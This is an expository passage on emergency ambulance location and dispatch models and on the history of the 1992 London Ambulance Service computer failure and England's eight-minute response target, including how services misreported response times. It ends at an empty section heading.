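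Suppose each ambulance is busy 40% of the time, and each base reaches only its own community within eight minutes. The first ambulance goes to the town and covers 60% of calls there, or 48% of all calls. A second would add 19.2 percentage points in the town and 12 in the village, so it also goes to the town. A third would add only 7.7 points in the town, so it goes to the village.

The order depends on *q*. If ambulances were busy less than a quarter of the time, the second ambulance would go to the village. Under this objective, a service that grows busier without buying vehicles will therefore tend to move them out of small places.

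The model is simple because it makes two strong assumptions: an ambulance in a quiet village is as busy as one in town, and whether one ambulance is out has no bearing on whether another is. A related model, the maximum available location problem, adds a reliability threshold to the time limit. It counts only people whose chance of finding an ambulance free within the limit meets that threshold. With *q* at 40% and a required reliability of 90%, people with two ambulances in range are not counted, because the chance that at least one is free is 84%. A third ambulance raises the chance to 94%, and they are then counted in full.

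Richard Larson's *hypercube* queueing model drops the assumption that ambulances are busy independently of one another. It records each unit as free (0) or busy (1), so three units have eight possible states, from 000 to 111. MIT's *5.4 Hypercube Queueing Model* explains that these states are the corners of a cube, or of a hypercube when there are more units. The system moves along an edge whenever a call makes a free unit busy or a busy unit finishes a job. In the long run, it must enter each state as often as it leaves it. This gives one equation per state, and solving the equations gives the share of time spent in each state.

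A textbook case, *5.4.3 Three-Server Example (infinite Line Capacity)*, has three units that are each busy about half the time. If they were busy independently, all three would be out 12.5% of the time. According to the published probabilities, all three are out nearly 24% of the time, and callers are waiting in a queue for about half of that time. Calls arrive in bunches and the units cover for one another, so they tend to be out together. Daskin's formula would give a caller within range of all three an 87.5% chance of finding one free, but the true chance is about 76%.

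This accuracy takes a lot of computation, because *N* units require 2ᴺ equations, or 32,768 for fifteen units. Larson (1974), in *Approximating the Performance of Urban Emergency Service Systems*, gave an approximation that needs only *N* equations and comes within 2% of the exact answer for most measures. Both versions only evaluate plans, so the planner has to look for the best one by proposing a set of bases and districts, checking the results, and trying again.

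Larson thought this an advantage, since most earlier models were designed to improve a single measure, usually average travel time. The hypercube also reports how busy each unit is and the mean travel time to each small area, so a planner can watch for "spatial inequities" while improving the average. However, the model assumes that the length of a job does not depend on its location, which fits rural areas badly. An ambulance sent to a village 20 minutes away is gone for longer than one sent around the corner.

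### Why the closest vehicle can be the wrong one

Chaiken proved in *Allocation of Emergency Units* (1971) that always sending the closest free vehicle does not necessarily minimise average travel time. In *Response Areas for Two Emergency Units* (1971; published as a journal article in 1972), Carter, Chaiken and Ignall worked out where the boundary between two units' areas should run instead.

MIT's *5.3.3 Nonhomogeneous Rectangular City Example*, from a textbook by Larson and Amedeo Odoni, gives a numerical example of the result. The city is two miles long. Unit 1 stands a quarter of a mile from the eastern edge, and Unit 2 stands a mile west of Unit 1. Half of all calls come from the strip east of Unit 1, and the rest are spread evenly over the city. Each unit is busy a little under half the time.

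Under the closest-vehicle rule, the boundary lies halfway between the units, but the boundary that minimises average travel lies 0.08 miles closer to Unit 1. Between the two boundaries, Unit 2 answers calls even though Unit 1 is nearer, and travels up to 0.16 miles farther than Unit 1 would. This keeps Unit 1 free for the next call, which has an even chance of coming from the busy strip. If Unit 1 were already on a call, Unit 2 would have to drive at least a mile to reach the strip.

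The boundary cuts average travel by only 0.17%, but it shrinks the gap between the two units' workloads by 16%. According to MIT, planners who used these methods mostly wanted more even workloads, even though the calculation minimises travel time. The principle holds for one-way streets and for road networks in general, and Rick Jarvis extended it to any number of units, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Spatially Distributed Queues*.

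So the closest-vehicle rule is very nearly optimal in this example, which supports the first responders who wanted Pettet and others to keep it. Green and Kolesar recall that in New York the team's elaborate model of which companies to send first made sense only in the most stressed neighbourhoods, where companies were often out. The fire department reduced such work to ranked lists of high-priority alarm boxes.

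A coverage objective gives a program more freedom to pass over the closest vehicle. If one ambulance is two minutes away and another is seven, both meet an eight-minute threshold, so sending the second does not lower the score even though the patient waits five minutes longer.

### London automates the choice

In October 1992 the London Ambulance Service, which served 6.8 million residents, began using a program to make most of its decisions about which vehicle to send. The fullest account of what followed is the South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993).

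Under the old system, call takers wrote each emergency on a paper form, looked up the address in a map book and put the form on a conveyor belt. An allocator for one of three divisions chose an ambulance, and a colleague telephoned its station or passed the job to a radio operator. The national ORCON standards allowed three minutes for these steps, and 14 minutes from taking the call to arriving at the scene. London fell far short of both. The managers who took over in 1990 were under pressure to improve and saw automation as the main way to do it.

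They wanted a system that let call takers send ambulances themselves. The program would propose the nearest available vehicle, and the call taker could accept it immediately if the vehicle could arrive within 11 minutes. A human allocator would decide only when no vehicle was that close. The rule ignored how sending a vehicle would affect cover for later calls, so in the terms of the coverage models it was a pure closest-vehicle policy.

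The "nearest available" ambulance was the one the computer's records showed as nearest and available. A tracking system called Datatrak reported each vehicle's location. Crews reported their status by pressing buttons on a terminal in the cab, in a set order, as they accepted a job, reached the patient and became free. The design required both the location data and the status reports to be almost perfect.

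Months of partial operation in 1992 had shown that the system's data on ambulance position and status were unreliable. Radio black spots blocked messages, and the channels became congested at shift changes, when every crew tried to log on. Some crews took a different vehicle from the one the computer had assigned, or forgot to press the status buttons while dealing with a patient. An error in a formula hid every 53rd vehicle in the fleet until October. The allocation software also had bugs and sometimes missed the nearest ambulance, though the inquiry attributed most wrong choices to bad position and status data.

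During those months human allocators could catch many of these mistakes, because they had paper records and worked beside the radio operators. At 7 a.m. on Monday 26 October, managers rearranged the control room, separated allocators from radio operators, dropped the paper records, merged the three divisions into one London-wide pool and told staff to use only the vehicles the computer proposed.

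### How the errors compounded

Staff kept up with the errors while the morning was quiet. As calls increased, the computer had the wrong position or status for more vehicles, and the inquiry identified several effects that reinforced one another.

- The program sent vehicles that were not the closest, or sent several to one incident. Both left fewer ambulances for the next call.
- When a crew's button presses did not arrive in the expected order, the computer put the incident back on the waiting list, although an ambulance had already gone.
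- Each inconsistency produced an exception message for staff to resolve, and unresolved messages produced more messages. The lists grew until entries scrolled off the top of the screen and staff missed them.
- The longer lists slowed the computer. So did the shortage of nearby vehicles, since the program needed more processing to work out routes for distant ones.
- Patients' families rang again to ask where the ambulance was. The average time that a call rang before anyone answered peaked at about ten minutes.

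Daskin's formula gives a rough idea of how much coverage falls when a dispatch system loses track of vehicles. In an invented example, three ambulances are within range of a district and each is busy 40% of the time, so a caller there has a 94% chance that at least one is free. If the computer has lost track of a quarter of the free ones, each is usable only 45% of the time, and the chance of finding a usable one falls to 83%. When none is usable, an ambulance comes from farther away and is out for longer, which makes the others busier and reduces coverage further. The same feedback loop occurred in London.

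Staff then took reasonable steps that made things worse. They cleared the queue of exception messages to speed up the computer, which probably left more incidents without an ambulance. Managers had ordered crews to stay off the voice radio, which let more of the computer's instructions get through, but crews and controllers had been using voice contact to correct wrong instructions.

Managers suggested that the two days had been unusually busy. The inquiry found that ambulances had carried fewer patients than on an average October day, and that calls were only 6% above average after adjusting for the extra repeat calls, which made up much of the apparent surge. Some ambulances took several hours to arrive, according to The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss*.

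On the afternoon of 27 October the control room went back to printing call details and having staff choose the vehicles. This worked tolerably until just after 2 a.m. on 4 November, when the system locked up. A programmer had left in code that used up a little memory each time an ambulance went out, and after three weeks none remained. The backup computer did not take over because nobody had set it up to work with the printers the service had added as a stopgap. Staff switched to pen and paper, and the disruption was small because few calls come in at that hour.

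The November crash was thus an ordinary software failure, and it did far less damage than the October breakdown, in which the computer kept running. The inquiry wrote of the two days in October that "overall the system did what it had been designed to do".

### What the inquiry blamed

The inquiry blamed many parties, but it attributed much of the failure to the timetable and the managers who set it. Consultants had advised in 1990 that even a ready-made package would take 19 months and that anything else would need considerably more time and money. Managers chose custom software and planned to launch it in January 1992, less than a year after advertising for suppliers in February 1991. Most bidders questioned the date, and the project team told them it was not negotiable.

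The winning bid, at £937,463, was about £700,000 below the next one and included only £35,000 for the dispatch software. The small firm that wrote the software had never built a system of this kind. A fire service that gave a reference for the firm warned that the firm's staff were overstretched, but the project team did not show this warning to the ambulance service's board. The inquiry believed that no software house could have met the requirement in the time, so it was fairly gentle with the firm.

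Nobody tested the complete system under a full load before the launch. On launch day, 81 known faults remained open, including two severe enough, on the service's own scale, to keep the system out of use. Staff had trained so far in advance that they had forgotten much of what they learned, and control staff and crews had trained separately.

Managers had repeatedly accused crews of sabotaging the equipment. The inquiry found only circumstantial evidence, and judged that any deliberate misuse would have been one of many contributing factors. Crews had some grounds for disliking the system. It sent the nearest vehicle regardless of its home station, so successive jobs took crews farther from their base, and they ended shifts in unfamiliar districts with a long drive home.

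London's dispatch program minimised the distance to each incident, using data that were often wrong, while managers were trying to meet the ORCON times. The inquiry says that this pressure on managers contributed to the rush to introduce the system, and that a culture of "fear of failure" may have kept them from seeing its faults. A better allocation rule would not have prevented the breakdown, because the hypercube model and Daskin's would both have needed the same information about which ambulances were free.

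The inquiry team consisted of the head of another ambulance service, a computer auditor and a former industrial conciliator. The regional health authority that oversaw the London service had appointed them, which is a reason for some caution, but they also criticised the authority for accepting bland assurances instead of commissioning an independent technical review. The health secretary, Virginia Bottomley, told Parliament that the report had found failures "on all sides" (Hansard, 1993). The chairman of the ambulance service's board resigned.

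No one knows how many patients the breakdown harmed. The press reported 20 deaths, and a trade union said the computer had led directly to patients' deaths. The inquiry answered that coroners had considered 26 cases since November 1991 and had not blamed the ambulance service for a death in any of them. This offers limited reassurance, because coroners rule on individual deaths and it is often impossible to show that a particular patient would have lived had the ambulance come sooner. Comparing the outcomes of patients who called on those two days with those of similar patients on other days would have been a better test, but nobody did this.

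The inquiry still wanted London to automate, and found "very little wrong with the overall concepts". It questioned the single London-wide pool and the removal of human judgement, but not the rule of sending the nearest vehicle. It proposed a new system in stages over about four years. At first the computer would only take calls and locate addresses. Later it would show allocators where the ambulances were, and then suggest a vehicle for a person to approve. Call takers would send ambulances themselves only after everyone trusted the suggestions, and only when the vehicle was close, perhaps within ten minutes. The inquiry also recommended that the service tell MPs and patients' representatives what percentage of calls it reached within 8 and 14 minutes.

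## England's eight-minute ambulance target, 1996–2007

The time standards that London's managers were struggling to meet in 1992 dated from 1974, when the National Health Service took over ambulance services in England and Wales from local councils. The councils had worked to different standards for no good reason. According to Bevan and Hamblin, the government replaced these with national standards based on an operational research consultancy study, hence the name ORCON. In metropolitan areas, ambulances were supposed to reach half of all emergency calls within 7 minutes and 95% within 14. Elsewhere the limits were 8 and 20 minutes.

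The same standards applied to a cardiac arrest and a broken wrist, and nobody enforced them. A health minister said in Hansard (1991) that response times "have always been recommended rather than mandatory". New guidance had just relaxed the urban standards slightly, because of heavier traffic, and tightened the rural ones, because of better roads. By November 1996, according to Hansard (1996), every English service was supposed to reach half of its emergency calls within 8 minutes, and 95% within 14 minutes in urban areas or 19 in rural ones.

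A review that year led to a system that sorted calls by urgency. Category A was for emergencies that might be immediately life-threatening, Category B for other serious cases, and Category C for everything else. By March 2001 each service had to reach 75% of Category A calls within eight minutes, in town or country. Turner and Nicholl (2002), in *The Performance of Staffordshire Ambulance Service*, explain that the review had recommended 90% and that 75% was an interim figure. In 1997–98 only Staffordshire reached 75%, according to Hansard (1998).

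### Why eight minutes

The case for the target rested on heart attacks and cardiac arrest. Officials said meeting it could save up to 1,800 lives a year among people under 75. The best evidence that Bevan and Hamblin cite is a Scottish study of cardiac arrests between 1991 and 1998, published five years after the review. Among patients an ambulance reached within 14 minutes, 6% lived to leave hospital. The researchers estimated that between 8% and 10% would have done so if ambulances had reached them in eight or five minutes.

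That evidence supports faster responses, but it doesn't show that eight minutes is a special threshold. The health minister Rosie Winterton went beyond it when she told Parliament that the standard was based on "the optimum time limit for intervention in heart attack cases" (Hansard, 2003). Like any threshold, the target gave a service no more credit for reaching a patient in cardiac arrest in five minutes than in eight.

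Most of the patients covered by the eight-minute target were not in cardiac arrest. The Department of Health's 2005 review put life-threatening emergencies at only 10% of emergency calls, and the National Audit Office's *Transforming NHS ambulance services* later found that services had applied the target to a much wider group than the government intended. For cardiac arrest, the Scottish researchers suggested saving time by giving defibrillators to firefighters, who have many more stations than the ambulance service.

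### Stars, and the managers who could lose them

The government began awarding stars to hospitals in 2001 and to ambulance services in 2002. Each organisation got zero to three stars, based on a few "key targets" and a longer list of lesser measures. National and local newspapers published the ratings. In the first year, the health secretary called the twelve hospitals with no stars the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. Ambulance chiefs faced the same threat until the ratings ended in 2005.

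The eight-minute target was the hardest of the key targets for ambulance services. In 2004–05, a service that reached 75% of Category A calls in time took no penalty points. One that reached between 65% and 74% took two points, and one below 65% took six, which was enough on its own to leave it with no stars. Managers were therefore optimising a score that changed only at 65% and 75%. A rise from 64% to 65% could save a chief executive's job, while a rise from 66% to 73% made no difference to the points.

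Ambulance services responded to the target. The table, based on Bevan and Hamblin's figures, shows how many services met each standard, out of 32 in the first year and 31 in the last.

| Standard | Place in the star ratings | Met it in 2000–01 | Met it in 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of Category A within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 26 |
| 95% of Category A within 14 minutes (urban) or 19 (rural) | Key target | 19 | 25 |
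| 95% of Categories B and C within 14 or 19 minutes | Lesser target for most of the period | 13 | 7 |
| 75% of Categories B and C within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 |

The worst service's score for Category A rose from 42% to 68%. The worst score for reaching Category B and C patients within eight minutes, which did not count towards star ratings, fell from 35% to 27%. That fall is hard to fault, since calls are sorted so that less urgent patients can wait. The third row is more worrying, because Category B patients were seriously ill and the limit for reaching them was already 14 or 19 minutes. When that target lapsed for six months in 2004, performance against it got worse.

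### The same target without the stars

Wales adopted the same target, also for 2001, but published no rankings and sacked nobody for missing it. When its service fell short, the Welsh government lowered the target to 65% in 2004 and 60% in 2005, but the service missed both. From 2004, Scotland reached fewer than 60% of Category A calls within eight minutes, and Northern Ireland reached 51% in 2005–06. England's average had passed 75% in 2003.

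Bevan and Hamblin treat this as a natural experiment and conclude that a target works when missing it damages reputations. Their strongest comparison is with Wales, because Scotland and Northern Ireland had later deadlines. Spending does not explain the gap between England and Wales, since the Welsh service spent more per head than rural English services and did worse. Sparse population does not fully explain it either, because some of the worst Welsh results came from places that were not remote.

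Wales differed from England in more than its ratings. Its auditors found rigid shift patterns, old ambulances that kept breaking down, and botched purchases of new vehicles and control systems. The authors think the threat of a published zero rating would have forced managers to fix these problems sooner. They may be right, but one badly run service is weak evidence for a general rule. They also accept that they cannot separate managers' fear of a bad reputation from their fear of dismissal. Richard Hamblin was not a detached observer, because he worked for the Healthcare Commission, which published the last star ratings, and had carried out part of the official analysis of altered times described below.

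### How a service could really get faster

Staffordshire's ambulance service had the best record in England, so the Department of Health paid Turner and Nicholl, of the University of Sheffield, to find out whether the record was accurate and how the service had achieved it. In 1994–95 the service reached 56% of emergency calls within eight minutes. By 2000–01 it reported reaching 87% of Category A calls and 82% of other emergency calls within that time.

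Much of the method came from the United States. Managers forecast demand by the hour and moved ambulances between roadside posts to match it, closing stations that did not fit the plan. Dispatchers sent a vehicle within a minute of the call, before the caller had finished explaining. Other services took two or three minutes. Off-duty staff, managers and trained volunteers went to nearby patients.

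In a sample of 271 Staffordshire calls from 1999, the median straight-line distance from vehicle to patient was 2.4 kilometres, compared with 3.1 from the nearest of the old stations. This comparison understates the improvement because it assumes that the nearest station always had an ambulance available. If one call in ten had needed a vehicle from the second-nearest station, the average distance under the old system would have been 4.3 kilometres, compared with the actual average of 3.5. These gains did not depend on record-keeping at the scene.

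Other services improved by more ordinary means. Essex bought vehicles and improved its staffing. London was still the worst in England in 2000–01, at 42%, but eventually reached 75.1% under a plan that auditors of the Welsh ambulance service held up as a model.

### The spike at eight minutes

Turner and Nicholl also noticed that in 1997 the number of Staffordshire responses at each minute fell abruptly at nine minutes, instead of tailing off smoothly after its peak as it should. The drop moved to eight minutes once the new standard made clear that eight was the limit.

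The researchers considered innocent explanations for the break in response times at eight minutes. If the roadside posts happened to lie just under eight minutes from most patients, the distances would show a similar break, but they did not. Two other ambulance services showed no such pattern. Crews might have driven faster as the deadline approached, but it is hard to see why they didn't drive that fast on every call. Between 1995 and 1997 the median response time fell by two minutes while the median time at the scene rose by four, which suggested that some travel time had been recorded as time at the scene.

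Selective checking explains part of the spike in recorded times just under eight minutes. Crews sometimes forgot to report their arrival, which made their recorded times too long. Control staff reviewed every time just over eight minutes and shortened it if the crew had arrived earlier, but they had no reason to review times already under eight. If staff did this honestly, the percentage within eight minutes was correct, but the corrections still created a false spike.

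From the distances and recorded times, the researchers calculated that Staffordshire's vehicles were averaging more than 70 miles an hour by road, compared with about 45 at another service. Even without volunteers and other lone responders, Staffordshire's average was more than 60. They concluded that staff had recorded some times as shorter than they were, but that the service was probably still meeting the 75% target.

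The Commission for Health Improvement, the inspectorate for the health service, then looked for the same pattern across England. Where it saw a break at eight minutes, it ran a test:

1. Count the Category A calls at each recorded time from 7:01 to 8:00.
2. Fit a straight line to those counts, giving more weight to times with more calls.
3. Extend the line to predict how many calls should fall between 8:01 and 9:00.
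4. Compare the prediction with the number the service recorded.

Suppose a service records 60 calls in the first ten seconds after seven minutes, 59 in the next ten, and so on down to 55 in the ten seconds before eight. If that trend continued, the next six intervals would contain 54, 53, 52, 51, 50 and 49 calls, a total of 309 for the minute. Some variation is normal, and a statistician might calculate that the count would lie between 270 and 348 95 times in 100. If the service recorded only 200, chance would be an unlikely explanation. In most of the services where the inspectors judged the break to be significant, the real count lay outside the service's own 95% range.

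The test is better at detecting alterations than at measuring them, because a call that staff move to just below eight minutes also raises the counts used to fit the line, and so raises the prediction. A break also does not show motive, as the crews in Staffordshire who forgot illustrate. One service had a spike at every whole minute, which the inspectors attributed to staff rounding times when they typed them in.

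About a third of ambulance services had altered times by hand. Public Finance's *Ambulance trusts fudge response data* (2003) reports that this changed recorded performance by between 2% and 6%. Jocelyn Cornwell, the inspectorate's acting chief executive, thought the most common causes were pressure to give the right answer and loyalty that had become "misplaced zeal".

### Late clocks and changed categories

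The regression test could not detect a service that started the clock late on every call, because a late start shortens every recorded time and leaves the curve smooth. Late starts probably mattered more than the manipulation the test could detect. Under the official definition, the clock started only when the call taker had established the details of the call, so recorded times already left out the first part of the conversation. A service that prolonged this part could send an ambulance while the caller was still talking and before the clock had started.

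West Yorkshire reported reaching more than 77% of its most urgent calls in time. Inspectors put the true figure nearer 60%, according to BBC News' *Ambulance call figures inaccurate* (2003), because the service was starting the clock late. Its managers denied fiddling the figures and blamed "a pure systems issue". With the lower figure, about 17 percentage points below the reported one, the service would have missed the target and lost all its stars. BBC News also reported that a leaked report by Staffordshire's chief executive, Roger Thayne, found that one service had recorded reaching 3.5% of its life-threatening calls in less than "zero minutes". The most likely explanation is that some ambulances arrived before the clock had started.

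Managers could also improve the figures by changing how calls were categorised. Suppose a service has 100 Category A calls and reaches 70 of them in time, scoring 70%. If staff later move ten of the late calls to Category B, the score rises to 70 out of 90, or 78%, even though no ambulance arrived any sooner.

The government left each service to decide what counted as life-threatening, and from 2001 to 2005 the share of calls in Category A varied fivefold between services, more than differences between patients could explain. The variation alone does not prove cheating, because services could have disagreed in good faith. It is also unclear whether a service trying to cheat would define Category A broadly or narrowly, since a broad definition takes in many easy calls close to a base, while a narrow one leaves fewer calls to rush to. The variation does make the league table unreliable, and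 it complicates the comparison with Wales. Welsh auditors found that English rules would have put only 0.6% more calls in Category A, but English services were not following one set of rules.

Staff at many services told inspectors that control rooms manipulated call categories, choosing them according to whether an ambulance could arrive within eight minutes or changing them afterwards. In 2003 the inspectorate had hard evidence of this from only one service. Winterton promised "serious consequences" for deliberate misreporting but kept the target, which NHS England did not replace until 2017.

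Three years later, whistle-blowers at one service contacted the health service's fraud investigators, and the Department of Health audited all 31 services. It found misreporting in six, according to Public Finance's *Trusts misreported response times* (2006). In four, the computer started the clock only after a detailed diagnosis or the clocks on different machines did not agree. In three, including Staffordshire, staff had mostly changed a call's category after the event to suit the time achieved. The West Midlands had both problems. Nobody proved that staff were choosing the category at the outset to fit the nearest ambulance.

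Wiltshire is the clearest case of staff altering response times by hand. The Audit Commission, which audited local public bodies, found that control staff there had changed the times of nearly 600 Category A and nearly 90 Category B calls between April 2005 and July 2006, according to Bevan and Hamblin. Inspectors had named Wiltshire as one of the worst offenders up to three years earlier, and it had changed its leadership at least twice since. The last star ratings covered the year to March 2005, so staff were still altering times after the ratings had ended. The target remained, and the auditors wrote that where managers' jobs depend on specific targets, "there will be pressure to meet those targets".

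In response, from April 2007 the Department of Health required ambulance services to get its approval before changing any computer system that recorded response times, and software suppliers agreed to lock the relevant settings. The Department had also decided to time responses from when the call reached the control room, so that there would be, in the words of its report *Taking Healthcare to the Patient* (2005), "no hidden dimensions to this target". That change took effect in April 2008.

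### Did ambulances leave the countryside?

Bevan and Hamblin report that some staff alleged that services had moved ambulances from rural areas into towns, where they could reach more people in eight minutes. They call such a move a logical response to the target, though they doubt that ministers would have found it acceptable. A program that maximised coverage would do the same, as the example of the town and the village showed, and a manager with that objective had the same reason to.

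The second key target, to reach 95% of Category A calls within 14 or 19 minutes, limited how long rural patients could wait, but only loosely. A service could miss the time limit on every call in a district that made up 4% of its total and still meet the target.

The few available figures are weak evidence of the opposite. More services met the 14- or 19-minute standard at the end of the period than at the start. In Staffordshire, responses that took 19 minutes or longer fell from over 5% in 1995 to between 1% and 2% in the following years, which Turner and Nicholl thought might reflect better cover for remote villages. But these are totals for whole services, based on records that staff sometimes altered. Settling the question would require comparing response times by district before and after 2002.

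### What paramedics said about care

In late 2003, 20 experienced paramedics in one mostly rural area gave long interviews about giving patients clot-dissolving drugs before they reach hospital, but kept returning to the eight-minute target. Price (2006), in *Treating the clock and not the patient*, reports that they thought the target was crowding out every other measure of quality and was open to "fiddling".

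Their most serious complaint was that the clock stopped when a car arrived, even if the patient still needed an ambulance. The service had introduced cars with a single crew member, who was not always a paramedic, but had added no full ambulances. Once a car had arrived, the target no longer gave anyone a reason to hurry the ambulance that would take the patient to hospital. Paramedics described waiting an hour or more for one, sometimes alone with a dying patient. The cars did not carry the heart-monitoring equipment needed to give clot-dissolving drugs, so meeting the target could delay a treatment the government was also promoting to save lives.

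They also objected to the use of volunteers. The service had trained them to bring a defibrillator to a cardiac arrest, but was now sending them to patients whose conditions they had not learned to recognise. For example, one paramedic said a volunteer may give oxygen to a patient who is hyperventilating, which is the wrong treatment.

Interviews with twenty people from one area cannot show how often any of this happened, and Price did not follow any patients. The interviews therefore do not fully support the conclusion that the target was "putting patients and ambulance crews at risk". But other evidence fits the paramedics' account. The National Audit Office found that services had been sending more vehicles than an incident needed and then standing some of them down. *Performance measurement and the UK emergency ambulance service* (Wankhade, 2011) quotes a training manager in a large northern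 service who said that training was "one of the first sacrificial lambs when it comes to meeting targets".

Crews in Staffordshire described similar strains. They spent their shifts in vehicles and at poorly maintained roadside posts, and missed talking together at the station after a bad job. But few of those Turner and Nicholl interviewed wanted to return to the old system, which they thought had served patients badly.

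### How much of the improvement was real

The main defence of the target is that manual corrections were too small to explain the largest rises in scores. The inspectorate estimated that these corrections had added at most 6 percentage points to a service's score, while scores had risen by up to 20 points since 1999. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that the ratings produced substantial improvements.

The two figures are not quite comparable. Both are maximums, and they may come from different services. More importantly, the six points cover only the times that staff changed by hand. They leave out clocks that were started late, which seem to have added about 17 points in West Yorkshire, and calls that changed category.

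Even so, most of the national improvement was probably genuine. If every English service had gained the full six points by altering times, which two-thirds of them had not, the national average would still have been around 70%, some ten points above Wales and Scotland. After the 2006 audit, officials adjusted the figures for the six services that had misreported, and the average fell only to about 74%. Staffordshire's vehicles really were closer to their patients. However, a good many services that reported 75% or 76% may not have met the target.

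It is unclear whether the target saved 1,800 lives a year. Turner and Nicholl checked the outcomes of cardiac arrests in Staffordshire in 1999, when its ambulance service was already much faster than the rest of England's. Crews had restored a pulse in about 12% of patients by the time they reached hospital, up from the 9% the service had reported three years earlier. Of the 311 patients the researchers could trace, six lived to go home, a rate similar to those in other British studies. Six survivors are too few to show whether the faster ambulances had helped, and the government had no national figures that could. An MP asked in May 2004 whether ambulance services had a national standard for clinical performance, and the reply recorded in Hansard (2004) began with the eight-minute target.

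## Writing survival and fairness into the objective, 2002–2025

Coverage models and England's eight-minute target measure only whether a response falls within the limit, not by how much it beats or misses it. *Ambulance Location for Maximum Survival* (Erkut, Ingolfsson and Erdoğan, 2007) replaced the threshold with a *survival function*, which gives a patient's chance of survival for each response time. Its model places stations to maximise the expected number of survivors.

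One of the four curves they considered comes from a 2003 study of cardiac arrests in Ontario by De Maio and others. If *t* is the ambulance's response time in minutes, the chance of living to leave hospital is:

*s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.679 + 0.262t))*

| Response time (minutes) | 0 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival | 34% | 12% | 5.9% | 3.6% | 0.3% |

The early minutes matter most. Cutting a response from one minute to zero adds 5.6 percentage points to the patient's chance of survival, while cutting it from ten minutes to nine adds one point. An eight-minute threshold gives an immediate response and an eight-minute response the same score, although the chance of survival falls from 34% to 5.9% between them.

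To put the curve into a location model, let *dᵢ* be the demand at point *i* and *tᵢⱼ* the response time from site *j*. The variable *xⱼ* is 1 if there is a station at site *j*, and *yᵢⱼ* is 1 if that station serves point *i*. The program must then:

- maximise *Σᵢ dᵢ Σⱼ s(tᵢⱼ)yᵢⱼ*, the expected number of survivors
- keep *Σⱼ yᵢⱼ = 1* for every demand point, so that exactly one station serves it
- keep *yᵢⱼ ≤ xⱼ*, so that only open stations serve anyone
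- keep *Σⱼ xⱼ ≤ p*, the number of stations the authority can afford

The survival curve is nonlinear, but the planner can calculate *s(tᵢⱼ)* for every pair of places beforehand, so the program stays linear. Erkut and colleagues solved it for Edmonton, Canada, in about a second.

### Which patients the minutes matter for

The evidence that faster treatment improves survival is strongest for cardiac arrest. Erkut and colleagues cite a study in casinos, where security officers had trained to use defibrillators and video showed exactly when each patient collapsed. Of the patients who got a shock within three minutes of collapsing, 74% survived, compared with 49% of those who got one later. Most other studies rely on bystanders' estimates of the time of collapse or leave it out.

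The shape of the curve is less certain. Two of the four curves, from King County in Washington State and from King County and Tucson combined, cover only patients with ventricular fibrillation, a heart rhythm that a shock can correct. The Ontario and Amsterdam curves cover everyone whom crews treated for cardiac arrest. One of the King County formulas is a straight line that predicts no survivors after a long enough wait, although between 3% and 20% of such patients lived. All four curves compare patients whom help happened to reach sooner or later, so some of the difference in survival may be due to where people collapsed and who was with them. De Maio's team adjusted for age, witnesses and bystander resuscitation, which removes part of that problem.

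A faster ambulance also cannot recover time lost before anyone calls, so taking a minute off the drive does little for patients who are found late. In one simulation, Erkut and colleagues assumed that nobody sees or hears 39% of cardiac arrests, and that in those cases the call comes an average of half an hour after the collapse.

For most other emergencies, the evidence that faster response improves survival is weak. *Optimization-based Operation of an Ambulance Fleet* (Guigues, Kleywegt and Nascimento, 2022) cites thirteen studies and concludes that survival often falls as response times grow, but that the effect varies greatly with the emergency and the treatment and is sometimes hard to detect. *Patient-Aware Logistics in Emergency Medical Services* (Watzinger, 2026) cites researchers who criticise response-time targets because most emergencies show no correlation between response time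 and outcome. Speed may still help these patients, since deaths are rare in many categories and ambulances tend to hurry most for the sickest people, which can hide a benefit. But with such weak evidence, nobody can draw a reliable survival curve for a fall or a seizure.

Researchers have filled the gap with expert judgement. Watzinger asked a panel of experts to agree on curves for categories of patient in the German state of Baden-Württemberg. In simulations, dispatch rules that used such categories could greatly shorten the drive to the patients given priority, but the gain depended on how well dispatchers could recognise those patients from the call. Guigues and colleagues weight response time by the type of emergency and also score how well the crew's skills fit the emergency. Tested on more than two years of calls from Rio de Janeiro, their program gave shorter response times and better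 matches than earlier methods. These scores help rank decisions, but a 5% rise in an expert-agreed score does not necessarily mean that 5% more lives were saved.

### What the curve changed in Edmonton

Erkut and colleagues ran three simple programs on a problem with 180 demand points and 16 possible station sites, for every number of stations from one to 16. They then estimated the survivors under each plan with Larson's approximate hypercube model. Plans that maximised coverage gave up to 7.7% fewer survivors than plans that maximised survival, and plans that minimised average travel gave up to 23.5% fewer. Minimising the average counts a 20-minute response as twice as bad as a 10-minute one, so the program will lengthen short trips to shorten long ones, even though few patients in cardiac arrest survive a wait of either 10 or 20 minutes.

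Going from eight stations to nine reduced the expected number of survivors, because the coverage program rearranged the stations to bring outlying areas just inside the limit. Thirteen stations could cover the whole city, so the program assigned no value to a fourteenth.

These gains shrank when the coverage models became more realistic. If travel times vary from trip to trip, places just inside or just outside the limit all have some chance of a response in time, so coverage fades gradually with distance, much as survival does. With random travel times in both models, switching to the survival objective added 0.9% more survivors on average, and none in half the cases. With busy ambulances but fixed travel times, it added 0.6%. With random travel times and busy ambulances together, the team compared 126 combinations of fleet size and workload. The two objectives tied in 51, survival did better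 in 43 and coverage in 32. The survival objective could do worse because the program optimised an approximation and was not certain to find the best plan even for that.

For six ambulances that are each busy 30% of the time, the simplest coverage model gave 762 expected survivors. Changing its objective to survival raised this to 809, but so did keeping the coverage objective and accounting for either random travel times or busy ambulances. According to Jagtenberg, later simulations of two Dutch services similarly showed that smoothing the coverage threshold made very little difference to response times. A survival curve therefore seems to improve a crude model substantially, but a careful one much less.

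The survivor estimates are far too high because the team applied a cardiac arrest survival curve to every urgent call. They write that a tenth station would save 15 more lives a year "in cardiac arrest cases". In nearby Calgary, chest pain, heart problems and cardiac arrest together made up 17% of top-priority calls in 2004. If Edmonton was similar, the station would save at most three more lives a year. The percentage comparisons are more reliable if cardiac arrests occur in roughly the same places as other urgent calls.

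The test of whether the curve's shape matters was also weaker than it looks. The team tried two alternative curves and got identical station plans, but one alternative was the other divided by two. Halving every plan's score cannot change the plans' ranking, so the test compared only two shapes, both derived from the same survival formula.

### Fairness rules for the town and the village

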